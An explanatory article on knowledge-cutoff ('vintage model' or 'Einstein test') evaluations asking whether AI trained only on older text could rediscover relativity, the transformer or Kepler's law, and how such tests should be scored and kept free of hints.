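# Knowledge-cutoff tests: can an AI trained only on earlier knowledge rediscover later scientific breakthroughs?

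## What is a knowledge-cutoff test, and who proposed it?

A knowledge-cutoff test checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can make a discovery it has not read about. The tester picks a known breakthrough, withholds everything written after some earlier date, and sees whether the system reaches the breakthrough anyway. In the best-known version, the target is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915, and the cutoff is 1911. The system has Isaac Newton's mechanics, James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, which assumes that light travels at the same speed for every observer in steady motion. It lacks the finished theory of general relativity, in which gravity results from matter curving space and time. The tester gives the system a problem that physicists of 1911 had not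 solved, such as why Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and examines its answer.

An AI's answer is easier to check when the target is an old discovery. Physicists have tested general relativity for a century, so an evaluator can tell a correct answer from one that merely sounds good. A new theory about an open question could take years to confirm.

### Training, tokens and cutoffs

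The systems tested are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine what text it produces for a given input. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous body of text, and a training program adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. The model predicts one token at a time, and a token is about three quarters of an English word on average. One such model, described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), has 13 billion parameters and learned only from text older than 1931.

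After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers use example answers or rewards to teach it to follow instructions and work through problems in steps.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest material its developer intends to include in the training data. Every model has one, if only because developers must stop collecting text before they finish training. In a knowledge-cutoff test, researchers deliberately set an earlier cutoff.

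The test requires a model trained only on earlier text because an ordinary model gives no usable evidence of rediscovery. Its pretraining text includes relativity textbooks, lecture notes, solved exercises and popular accounts. If it writes out a derivation of Einstein's equations, it may have reasoned its way there or reassembled derivations from its training data, and the output looks the same in both cases. Telling the model to pretend that the year is 1911 does not help much, because the instruction changes how the model writes without removing what it learned in pretraining.

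### Evans and the vintage model

The AI researcher Owain Evans made an early proposal to build models whose training data really ends at a past date in a short talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*. The transcript is undated, but Evans refers to 2024 models as current. He defines a vintage model as a language model trained on texts, and possibly images, up to a particular date, which could be 2019, 1900 or even 200 AD. Others have adopted the name, and Levine and colleagues credit him with it.

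Evans wanted such models for forecasting, the first reason he gives, as well as for discovery. Researchers add features such as document search and step-by-step reasoning to language models to make them forecast, and they need to know whether these additions work. Evans suggests borrowing the backtest from finance, where traders try a strategy on past prices. A model whose training data ends in 2019 would make predictions about the years up to 2024, and researchers could score them immediately. He is especially interested in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers would give the model the evidence as it accumulated and ask what would happen in the next six months, which human forecasters often got wrong. The model would not need to foresee the outbreak itself.

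Evans then applies the same method to invention. He suggests testing whether a model with a 1989 cutoff could reinvent ideas that have since proved their worth, such as the web, quantum computing, blockchains, behavioural economics and transformers (the design behind today's language models). Two of these ideas predate the cutoff, so the model would have been trained on a good deal of work on both. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the founding paper of behavioural economics in 1979, and physicists were writing about quantum computers in the early 1980s. Evans also considers a model with a cutoff of 1600, before Newton's laws, probability theory and the theory of evolution. He notes that these ideas may be simpler than recent ones but very hard to create from what people knew then.

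Evans also suggests using the test to measure the originality of a work, such as special relativity or Shakespeare's plays, instead of the ability of a model. One could take a model trained only on text from before the work appeared, give it hints toward the insight, and see whether it fills in the rest. One could also measure how improbable the actual text is under the model, which researchers call surprisal. This gives a number even when the model comes nowhere near the discovery by itself.

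The motivation for these tests includes training as well as testing. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, which is different from saying what is true or proposing a good scientific law. To improve on imitation, developers need examples of good answers. They can ask people to judge a model's output, or use a program that computes the right answer, as one can for a board game. Evans's talk adds the historical record as another source, because what happened after the cutoff shows which forecasts and ideas were good.

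Evans acknowledged that a modern model might need 50 trillion words, far more than survive from 1900, and that a state-of-the-art training run might cost upwards of $200 million. To make up for the shortage of text, he proposed having a second model rewrite each old document in many ways. To keep modern knowledge out, that second model should itself be a weaker one trained only on clean text from before 1900. To save money on models with recent cutoffs, developers could train one model in chronological order and save a copy at, for example, 2021 before training continues on later years. A cheaper substitute is a single modern model trained on dated documents, which users can ask for answers as of a given year. Evans did not count this as a true vintage model, because later knowledge could still leak into the answers.

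### The Einstein test

In January 2025, *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave the proposal a name and a more ambitious purpose, which was to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human intelligence in every domain. Benrimoh and colleagues worried that without agreed milestones nobody would know that a system had the potential for superintelligence until the system was already there. They proposed using the greatest insights in human history as test questions with known answers. To qualify, an insight must have changed human affairs, and its concepts must not have appeared in the written record in any appreciable form beforehand. In their worked example, special relativity, a machine receives all the information available before Einstein's 1905 publication, along with the problems that prompted his work. It passes if it produces ideas formally equivalent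 to the theory or broader than it. They also described a six-step procedure for running the test, supervised by an expert committee.

They believe a pass would show that a machine can at least match humanity's top intellectual achievements and so has the potential to surpass them. But matching them does not establish that potential. Einstein found special relativity with a human brain, so a machine that finds it has reached the level of an exceptional human on one problem. Their full name for the procedure, the "Einstein Test of SI Candidacy", fits the evidence better because it refers only to candidacy. They write that five or ten such insights would be extraordinary, and that the winning systems should then train on all current knowledge and try unsolved problems.

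Benrimoh and colleagues treat failure as weaker evidence than success. AI systems benefit from large amounts of data, and the written record of 1905 was much smaller than today's, so a machine might fail with the old record and still produce great insights from the modern one. But they also point out that the human brain develops its abilities from far less text than a language model consumes. If the brain's design explains this, a well-designed machine should be able to pass with only the 1905 record. They conclude that at least some future superintelligent systems ought to pass.

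Two months later, Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested a similar test, but he was sceptical of current AI methods. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI would produce a century of scientific progress in five or ten years. In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf replied that current methods would yield "a country of yes-men on servers". He wrote that he had been an excellent student who could predict the exam questions, but then found he was a mediocre researcher who could not invent what was not in a book. He argued that AI benchmarks reward the student's skill, since they consist of hard questions with known, closed answers. Breakthroughs need someone who doubts what the textbooks agree on, as Copernicus did when he put the sun at the centre.

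Wolf proposes the test only in a postscript to his essay. He suggests taking a recent discovery that a model should not know yet, a modern equivalent of special relativity, and seeing whether the model starts to produce the right questions about it. In the plan of Benrimoh and colleagues, by contrast, historians of science reconstruct the questions that motivated the original discoverer, and the model receives them at the start. Wolf thinks finding the question is central to discovery, so on his view a tester who supplies it has already done a large part of the discovering for the model. He offered no scoring method and called the problem open. In June 2025 he was still making the broader case to Fortune (Nolan, 2025, *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*).

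Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the test famous. He wanted a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. In April 2025 he told TIME's Billy Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that his test was whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information that Einstein had. He contrasted this with solving a problem that someone else has posed. He was fairly sure that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar award, but he considered coming up with equally interesting conjectures a different task.

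The first part of that forecast has come true. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium question about the equations of fluid flow, as the software developer Simon Willison recounts on his weblog. Wolf's remark that language models had not generated any new knowledge is therefore out of date. But the result does not refute his main point, because the model answered a question that people had posed, and Wolf had already said that he expected AI to produce superb proofs soon and would not count them as paradigm shifts.

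Hassabis has gone on restating the test, with different dates and targets:

- The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, has him proposing a rigorous "back test" with a cutoff of 1900 and both special and general relativity as targets.
- In September 2025, according to The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), he chose a cutoff of 1901 and special relativity alone.
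- Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, have a cutoff of 1910 and general relativity, with his verdict on the systems of the day: "For now, the answer is clearly no."
- On 17 February 2026, at the Indian Institute of Science, he gave the version with a 1911 cutoff and general relativity. IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026) has Einstein finding the theory in "1950", evidently a slip for 1915.

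The test's difficulty depends on the cutoff date. A model with a 1900 cutoff would have to discover special relativity before general relativity, whereas a model with a 1911 cutoff would already have special relativity in its training data. Hassabis seems to have meant the dates as illustrations rather than specifications.

Hassabis has also varied in how much he says passing the test would prove. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described it as one sign of AGI among several. He would also want to see a system invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, and would want it tested on tens of thousands of ordinary cognitive tasks to confirm that it had no glaring weaknesses. At the Indian Institute of Science, he called the relativity test a true test of full AGI. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports this stronger claim, quoting him as saying that a system that could pass "would be AGI",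 and also calls his proposal the "Einstein Test". It is hard to tell who thought of the test first. In an undated interview excerpted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he says that inventing hypotheses had always been one of his benchmarks for AGI, and gives relativity as an example.

Because these tests have different purposes, the same result would support different conclusions. Suppose a model with a 1911 cutoff produced general relativity when asked about Mercury's orbit. Benrimoh and colleagues would consider it a candidate for superintelligence, and Hassabis would have strong evidence of AGI but would want to see its other abilities. Wolf would point out that the model had not come up with the question itself. If a model fell short, Evans could still learn something by measuring how many hints it needed.

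### Four ways to withhold the answer

All of these proposals depend on keeping the answer from the system, and researchers have four ways of doing so. They can train a new model only on old text. Evans suggested this approach, and talkie and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) use it. It produces the most natural ignorance, but old text is scarce and later knowledge can slip in with it. Researchers can also alter a capable modern model's parameters until it can no longer recall the discovery, a procedure called unlearning, but traces may remain. A third option is to disguise the historical episode by changing the names and setting, so that an unaltered modern model has to work on the problem without recognising it. Finally, as Wolf's postscript suggests, they can test a modern model on papers that appeared after its own knowledge cutoff. This allows the use of strong models but limits the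 targets to scientific results from the months since the cutoff.

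## Which breakthroughs make good targets?

A good target discovery is missing from the written record at the cutoff, and an examiner can recognise it in an answer. Benrimoh and colleagues ask that it introduce new concepts, have a large effect on human affairs, and have a clear date that separates texts without the idea from texts with it. Experts must also be able to verify the answer, so the researchers start with physics and mathematics, where a specialist can prove that two theories in different notation are equivalent. The discovery must have taken creative thought, so the researchers leave out penicillin, which Alexander Fleming found by chance, and the periodic table, which they regard as the product of exhaustive search.

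These criteria can be hard to apply. The periodic table may qualify because Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in it and predicted the properties of the missing elements. Chemists found gallium, scandium and germanium between 1875 and 1886, so an examiner could compare a system's predictions with measured values. Benrimoh and colleagues also accept quantum mechanics, since they do not require a breakthrough to be quick or the work of one person. But physicists developed it between 1900 and the late 1920s, so there is no obvious cutoff date. A model with an 1899 cutoff would have to reproduce about 25 years of work by many people, while one with a 1924 cutoff would already have many of the partial answers.

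Relativity is the favourite target partly because its papers have exact dates and historians have studied its origins closely. Historians have also shown how much of the theory was in print before those papers.

### Special relativity

Nineteenth-century physicists thought of light as a wave in the ether, a medium that filled all space. If the Earth moves through the ether at about 30 kilometres per second, light should take slightly different times to travel equal distances along and across the direction of motion. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the difference in 1887 and did not find it. A model with a cutoff at the end of 1901 would have that result and several attempts to deal with it, which Darrigol (2005), in *The Genesis of the Theory of Relativity*, traces in detail:

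- George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz had each proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink along the direction of motion, by just enough to hide the effect.
- Lorentz had introduced a "local time", t′ = t − ux/c², for a system moving at speed u, where x is position along the direction of motion and c is the speed of light. He treated it as a calculating aid and kept t as the true time.
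- Joseph Larmor had most of the Lorentz transformations, the equations that convert one observer's positions and times into those of another observer in steady motion. He had also alluded to the slowing of moving clocks.
- Henri Poincaré had argued in 1898 that calling two distant events simultaneous depends on a convention. In 1900 he explained that local time is what moving observers would read on their clocks if they set them by exchanging light signals.

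By early 1905, more of the groundwork for special relativity had been published. Poincaré's book *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) contained the sentence "There is no absolute time". Emil Cohn and Alfred Bucherer had rejected the ether. In 1904 Lorentz extended his transformations to any speed below that of light, which in modern form gives t′ = (t − ux/c²)/√(1 − u²/c²). At the Earth's orbital speed the square root differs from 1 by only five parts in a billion, so the simpler formula without it had been accurate enough for nearly every experiment.

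Einstein started from two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and light has the same speed for all of them. He derived the transformations from these, whereas Lorentz had looked for changes of variable that preserved the equations of electromagnetism. Einstein's version has no ether and no true time. Two observers in relative motion can disagree about whether distant events happened at the same time, and neither is mistaken. He also predicted that a clock carried around a loop would show less elapsed time on its return than a clock that had stayed put. Darrigol finds nearly all the components of the 1905 paper in earlier work, but no predecessor who derived the transformations from the two postulates or reformed the concepts of space and time.

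Weinstein (2025), in *Convergences and Divergences*, traces the difference between Poincaré and Einstein to how they understood almost the same procedure for setting clocks. Poincaré thought it produced a convenient fiction alongside the true time of the ether, while Einstein used it to define what time is.

This difference is a problem for testers because no experiment on the electrodynamics of moving bodies can reveal it. As Darrigol explains, one can take any valid argument in Einstein's theory, call the times and lengths measured by one chosen observer "true" and everyone else's "apparent", and obtain a valid argument in Poincaré's theory. A system that tidied up Lorentz and Poincaré's work and kept the ether could therefore meet the standard Benrimoh and colleagues set for passing, formal equivalence, even though Lorentz and Poincaré had already developed most of the theory. Testers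 who care about the new concept of time have to make it the target and require an answer with no privileged observer.

The month of the cutoff matters too. Einstein's paper reached the journal on 30 June 1905 and appeared on 26 September, but Poincaré had published a short note with the exact transformations on 5 June. A dataset that ran to September would include Poincaré's note, which a cutoff at the end of 1904 would exclude.

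Historians still dispute how much of this work Einstein knew. Weinstein quotes a 1955 letter in which Einstein wrote that he had known Lorentz's 1895 work but neither Lorentz's later papers nor Poincaré's related investigations. The dispute hardly matters for the test, because a model trained on the whole printed record would start with all of this work, which is more than Einstein said he had.

In the same letter Einstein called the theory "ripe for discovery in 1905". Giacomini (2025), in *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*, goes further, arguing that the true revolution was Maxwell's electrodynamics and that special relativity was its necessary expression. On that view the theory would fail the before-and-after criterion. "Necessary" seems too strong, though, because Poincaré had every ingredient and still kept the ether for the rest of his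 life. A cutoff of 1901 makes a better test than one of early 1905, because it excludes Lorentz's final version and leaves more to discover. Textbook relativity also includes later additions, such as Hermann Minkowski's four-dimensional notation, which testers should not require of a system being tested against the 1905 paper.

### General relativity with a 1911 cutoff

Einstein presented the finished equations of general relativity on 25 November 1915, but the start of the discovery is harder to date. In 1907, while writing a review article, he had what he later called his happiest thought: a person in free fall feels no gravity. This led to the equivalence principle, which says that a person in a small closed box cannot tell whether gravity is pulling on the box or the box is accelerating. The training data for a model with a cutoff at the end of 1911 would include that principle, Minkowski's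 1908 account of space and time as a four-dimensional spacetime, and tensor calculus, the mathematics of curved spaces, which Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had set out by 1901.

The training data would even include a first prediction that gravity bends light. In *On the Influence of Gravitation on the Propagation of Light*, Einstein (1911) returned to a question he had treated a few years earlier because he now saw that astronomers could test one of the consequences. The paper appeared on 1 September 1911, so a cutoff of "1911" includes it only if the tester means the end of the year.

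The model would lack the link between gravity and curvature, and the equations that express it. *LLMs can't jump* (2026), by Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a timeline of the years in which Einstein worked these out. Between the summer of 1912 and early 1913, Einstein realised that he needed the mathematics of curvature and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. Grossmann identified the right mathematical object and came very close to the final equations, but the two rejected this approach because they wrongly concluded that its equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. They published a draft theory with different equations in 1913, and Einstein spent two more years defending and repairing it before returning to the abandoned approach.

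Testers can adjust the difficulty by moving the cutoff within this history. With a cutoff of 1906, a system would have to discover the equivalence principle and connect gravity with curved spacetime. With a cutoff of 1911, it would already have the equivalence principle but would still have to make that connection. With a cutoff of 1914, it would have the draft theory in its training data and could concentrate on finding the mistake, which is a much narrower problem.

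### The bending of starlight

Much of general relativity was in print by 1911, so a fluent answer about falling boxes and bent light could be a paraphrase of Einstein's early papers. The angle by which the Sun deflects starlight grazing its edge helps distinguish paraphrase from rediscovery.

The 1911 argument uses the equivalence principle. Imagine a box accelerating upwards through empty space while a beam of light crosses it. The floor rises during the crossing, so a person inside sees the beam curve downwards. If acceleration and gravity are indistinguishable, gravity must bend light as well. For a ray at the Sun's edge the angle is

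α = 2GM/(c²R),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and R its radius. The quantity GM/(c²R) is about 2.12 millionths for the Sun. Twice that is 4.24 millionths of a radian, or about 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein rounded the angle to four millionths and printed 0.83.

In November 1915 he used the full theory and obtained twice the angle:

α = 4GM/(c²R), or about 1.75 arcseconds.

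*The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (Will, 2014) explains the doubling. The 1911 calculation was correct but incomplete. It gives the same result as Newton's theory for a particle moving at the speed of light, which Henry Cavendish had worked out around 1784 and Johann von Soldner shortly after 1800. It leaves out the curvature of space near the Sun, which accounts for the second half of the deflection. A system therefore has to derive 1.75 to show that it has found something new, because 0.87 was already in print.

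Mercury's orbit provides a second check. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly, and after astronomers had accounted for the pull of the other planets, about 43 arcseconds per century of this shift remained unexplained. General relativity gives the extra shift per orbit as 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)), where a is half the orbit's long axis and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this is 0.1035 arcseconds. The planet completes about 415 orbits per century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. *Studies of inflation and dark energy with coupled scalar fields* (2015) gives the observed value Einstein was matching as 45 ± 5 arcseconds per century.

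Mercury is the weaker of the two checks because astronomers had published the discrepancy long before 1911, so a system could adjust a theory until it produced the known figure. Urbain Le Verrier, who had discovered the anomaly, explained it with an unseen planet called Vulcan, and the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested in 1894 that gravity might not follow an exact inverse-square law. Einstein's equations had no constant that he could tune to fit Mercury. The deflection of 1.75 arcseconds was not in the literature, so a system could not fit a theory to it.

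Rival theories show what we can and cannot conclude from the two numbers. *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019) gives the results for Gunnar Nordström's theory, a serious competitor in those years, and the deflection in the 1913 draft. Will describes the later theory of the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead.

| Theory | Deflection at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) | Mercury's extra shift |
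|---|---|---|
| Einstein's 1911 argument | 0.87 | not addressed |
| Nordström's theory | 0 | wrong value |
| Einstein and Grossmann's 1913 draft | 0.87 | wrong value |
| General relativity, 1915 | 1.75 | 43 arcseconds per century |
| Whitehead's theory, 1922 | 1.75 | 43 arcseconds per century |

Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that some targets could be scored on a continuous scale, by how near the system comes to a physical quantity such as an orbit. Such a score can miss progress. The 1913 draft was far closer to general relativity than the 1911 argument, yet both give a deflection of 0.87, so a score based on that angle would not distinguish them. A wrong theory can also give correct numbers. Whitehead designed his theory to reproduce the known results while keeping spacetime flat, but it failed because it predicted no effect of gravity on the frequency of light. An examiner would therefore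 have to read the derivation as well as the figure.

Testers who use the deflection of starlight as a check could also give the answer away. In Benrimoh and colleagues' procedure, the system may ask for the results of experiments that were possible at the time, and the testers supply them. Einstein's 1911 paper urged astronomers to photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse. If a system asked for that result, the testers would have to supply a value near 1.75 arcseconds, and the system would learn that the 1911 prediction was about half the measured value. Einstein had no such measurement to work from. Will recounts that expeditions went to the Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the weather was too bad anyway. Two British teams measured the effect in 1919 and reported 1.60 ± 0.31 and 1.98 ± 0.12 arcseconds. Testers should therefore withhold eclipse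 results if they want to use the deflection as a check.

### Discoveries in machine learning

A discovery in machine learning would avoid two weaknesses of relativity as a target. Far more digital text survives from 2011 or 2016 than from 1911, so developers could train a stronger model. The system could also test its ideas, since experiments in this field are computer programs.

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is one candidate, with a cutoff at the end of 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. It had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. But researchers had published the standard training method in 1986 and the type of network in 1989, and by 2011 several groups were training such networks on graphics chips. Researchers mainly lacked evidence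 that these methods would work so well at a larger scale. A system that picked this approach out of the 2011 literature would show good judgement about a neglected method, which is valuable but different from inventing a new concept.

The transformer, with a cutoff at the end of 2016, has the same difficulty. Earlier translation programs used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, a mechanism that computes how relevant each word of the original sentence is to the next word of the translation. By 2016 other researchers had applied attention between the words of a single sentence. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, which removed the recurrent part and relied on attention, making training much faster. Removing a standard component was bold, but the new design was close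 to what had already been published.

As a target, the transformer does have a convenient measure of success. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) reported an English-to-German score of 28.4 on BLEU, a standard scale for translation quality, more than two points above the best earlier result. An examiner could run a system's proposed design and compare scores, even if the design looked nothing like a transformer.

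Blind search also becomes possible when experiments need few resources. A program that tries thousands of network designs might stumble on a good one, the kind of discovery Benrimoh and colleagues want to exclude. They would let testers refuse an experiment that needs far more resources than the original discovery did, and a limit on computing time would serve the same purpose here. Testers would also have to supply the tools of 2016, because current machine-learning libraries include ready-made transformer components.

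Evans lists the transformer as a possible target but reports no trial of it. Tests that use modern material take other approaches, such as removing knowledge of a well-known algorithm from a current model or asking a model to predict recent papers.

### Inventions after 1930

Levine and colleagues suggest three targets for talkie, their model trained on pre-1931 text: Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography, the dry copying process behind the photocopier. They report no results for any of the three.

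Turing's paper fits the criteria best. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any logical statement is provable. Turing defined an idealised computing machine and proved that no such procedure exists. Alonzo Church reached the same conclusion in 1936 with a different formalism, and Turing showed that the two formalisms were equivalent, so an examiner could accept more than one form of answer and check it by proof. The drawback is that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which influenced both men, appeared in 1931, after talkie's cutoff.

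The helicopter is a poor target unless the test concerns a specific feature of Sikorsky's design. Étienne Oehmichen had already flown a helicopter around a one-kilometre circuit in 1924, and newspapers covered such flights. Xerography is easier to separate from earlier work. Physicists already knew that some materials conduct electricity only when light falls on them, and they had known since the eighteenth century that powder clings to charged surfaces. Carlson combined these two facts to copy a page. Patents have an advantage over scientific papers as targets because the inventor has to state exactly what is new and an examiner has already compared it with earlier work.

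Whether a target is fair also depends on the language of the earlier work that led to it. Levine and colleagues trained talkie mainly on English, but Hilbert and Ackermann wrote in German, and so did Einstein. A model like talkie could have a suitable cutoff for relativity and still lack most of the papers that Einstein's contemporaries argued over.

### Choosing with hindsight

Every target so far is an idea that turned out to be right. The tester knows which puzzle led to a breakthrough and which answer was correct, but nobody knew that at the time. Nordström's theory of gravity interested Einstein, and a system that proposed it from the 1911 literature would have done original and respectable physics. It would still fail the test, because the theory wrongly predicts that light doesn't bend near the Sun.

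A test made up only of revolutions also rewards a system for proposing revolutions. In the 1840s astronomers could not account for the motion of Uranus, and Le Verrier calculated that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Observers found Neptune close to the predicted position in 1846. Le Verrier later applied the same reasoning to Mercury's puzzling orbit and predicted another planet, Vulcan, which several people reported seeing but which does not exist. Newton's law could explain the orbit of Uranus but not that of Mercury, although the evidence looked much the same in both cases.

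Testers could include both by giving the orbit of Uranus to a system with a cutoff of 1845 and the orbit of Mercury to one with a cutoff of 1911. A system that always blamed the theory would fail on Uranus, and one that always suggested a hidden planet would fail on Mercury. Testers could also add puzzles that came from faulty measurements, where the best answer is to repeat the experiment. They should also count the wrong theories a system proposes, since a system that offers a hundred explanations of Mercury's orbit may include the correct one without being able to pick it out.

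## How should the question be put and the answer judged?

Benrimoh and colleagues set out a detailed procedure for the test. Their January 2025 version has six steps:

1. The developers describe their system and how they will train it. A committee of AI researchers, historians of science and experts in the relevant field checks that the training does not favour a particular answer.
2. The committee reveals the target discovery. The developers may not fine-tune the system for it.
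3. The committee assembles a dataset of everything known before the discovery. It can add real or simulated sensory data, because human discoverers also learned from their senses.
4. The system trains on these data under the committee's supervision, and can go back to them during the test.
5. The committee gives the system questions that nobody had answered at the time. Historians choose them by working out what the discoverers wanted to know before they knew what they would find. The wording should not even imply that an answer exists.
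6. A separate team supplies experimental results on request, if scientists of the period could have obtained them. Otherwise the system has to invent the missing technique. The team can refuse an experiment that would cost far more than the original discovery did.

The test ends when the system announces a solution or gives up. Benrimoh and colleagues want to allow giving up because otherwise a system might work on a hopeless question forever. Giving up still counts as a failure, as does an incomplete theory.

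A revised version from May 2026 reduces the procedure to four steps. It also makes the verdict a yes or no, whereas the 2025 version considered scores for near misses. If the system designs a new experiment, the testers must now make sure someone carries it out.

Revealing the target late gives only limited protection against developers tailoring a system to it, because physics and mathematics have few famous breakthroughs and any developer would guess that relativity is on the list. Late disclosure also makes the test expensive, since each target needs its own dataset and training run.

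The experimental service in step six would help with some discoveries more than others. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper on evaluating automated discovery, examines eight cases in which particle physicists introduced a new concept and finds that four involved no experiment at the outset. One argument for the Higgs boson, for example, was that without it the calculated probabilities of certain collisions would exceed 100%. A system working on such a problem needs to find a flaw in the mathematics, and laboratory results would not help it much.

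Benrimoh and colleagues leave much of the detail to a future committee, including the limits on time and computing power, the choice of experts, and the exact method for deciding whether an answer matches the discovery. The 2026 version also leaves open how many discoveries a system must reproduce to pass. Neither version specifies how many attempts a system may make at each discovery, and allowing many can make a pass almost meaningless.

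### Questions that contain the answer

Benrimoh and colleagues warn testers against hints, but one of their own examples gives a large one. They suggest asking a system with a cutoff just before special relativity to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, and the 2026 version keeps the example. The system would learn from the question that moving clocks run slow, which is one of the theory's most surprising conclusions. Physicists in 1904 were not trying to explain time dilation, because nobody had observed it. Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell first measured it directly in 1938.

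Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity opens with an example that would make a fairer question. Moving a magnet towards a coil of wire produces a current in the wire, and moving the coil towards the magnet at the same speed produces the same current. Physicists at the time explained the first case by an electric field around the moving magnet and the second by a magnetic force on the charges in the moving wire. Einstein thought a single effect, dependent only on the relative motion, should not need two explanations. Testers could describe both cases, using only what physicists already knew, and ask whether the explanations are satisfactory.

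Even this question gives the system a hint. Other physicists knew both explanations, but few saw a problem. A historian who picks this example out of thousands of pages passes on Einstein's judgement about what mattered. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue that formulating the question is often the discovery itself. If they are right, careful wording cannot remove the hint, and a tester can only record how much it helped.

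Mercury's orbit raises a similar problem for general relativity. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Einstein built the theory from general principles, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, rather than from data about Mercury, and turned to observations afterwards. He had hoped since 1907 that a new theory of gravity would explain the orbit, but he used the orbit as a check. Asking a system about Mercury therefore gives it a different problem from the one Einstein worked on, and shows it which discrepancy to take seriously. Astronomers around 1900 could not fully explain the Moon's motion either, and that discrepancy turned out to come largely from small irregularities in the Earth's rotation, which they were using as their clock.

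### BACON and Kepler's third law

Testers can also give the answer away through the data they select. Critics made this objection to BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the late 1970s. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that one version rediscovered forms of Ohm's law, the ideal gas law and Kepler's third law. Kepler's third law, which Johannes Kepler found in 1618, states that the square of the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

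The earliest version, BACON.1, worked on three imaginary planets, with distance D and period P:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

The program looks for a combination of columns that stays constant. When two columns rise together, it divides one by the other, and when one rises as the other falls, it multiplies them. D and P rise together, so it calculates D/P, which falls as D rises. It then multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P, which rises as D/P falls. Multiplying these two gives D³/P², which is 1 for every planet, as Kepler's law states.

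BACON's makers admitted contriving these numbers to fit the law exactly. Heeffer shows in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that the numbers also fit a quite different formula, P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5. A fourth planet at a distance of 16 would have distinguished the two formulas, because Kepler's law gives it a period of 64 and Heeffer's formula gives 69. BACON.3 later used realistic figures for six real planets and tolerated small errors, so the invented data are not the most serious problem.

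The more serious problem is that people had already chosen the columns. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, point out that Kepler had lists of where the planets appeared from Earth. He had to guess that he should compare distance and period, and he relied on a belief in mathematical harmony and on Copernicus's theory, which was still controversial. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected to BACON on similar grounds. They argued that people cannot separate representing a problem from the rest of their thinking, so a program that starts from a hand-coded representation gives a distorted picture of discovery.

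An experiment with people suggests that the choice of data columns matters a great deal. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), fourteen people received the planets' distances and periods, without being told what the numbers were, and looked for a law that fitted them. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close. Kepler, by Heeffer's account, had the necessary data for seventeen years before he found the law. The participants also knew they were looking for a law, the kind of clue that Benrimoh and colleagues want to keep from an AI.

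Better search methods can reduce the need for some of this help. *Flexible Bayesian Nonlinear Model Configuration* (2020) tried to recover Kepler's law from ten measurements of planets and their stars. A standard formula-searching program produced nothing meaningful until the researchers cut the ten variables to six or four. The paper's own method worked with all ten, and succeeded more reliably with more computing power, but people had still chosen those ten. Researchers also still run two-column tests. *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) recovers the law from the periods and orbit sizes of 13 bodies "without any prior knowledge of the underlying law". That claim is fair in that the method wasn't given the law, but the choice of two relevant variables already reflects knowledge of it.

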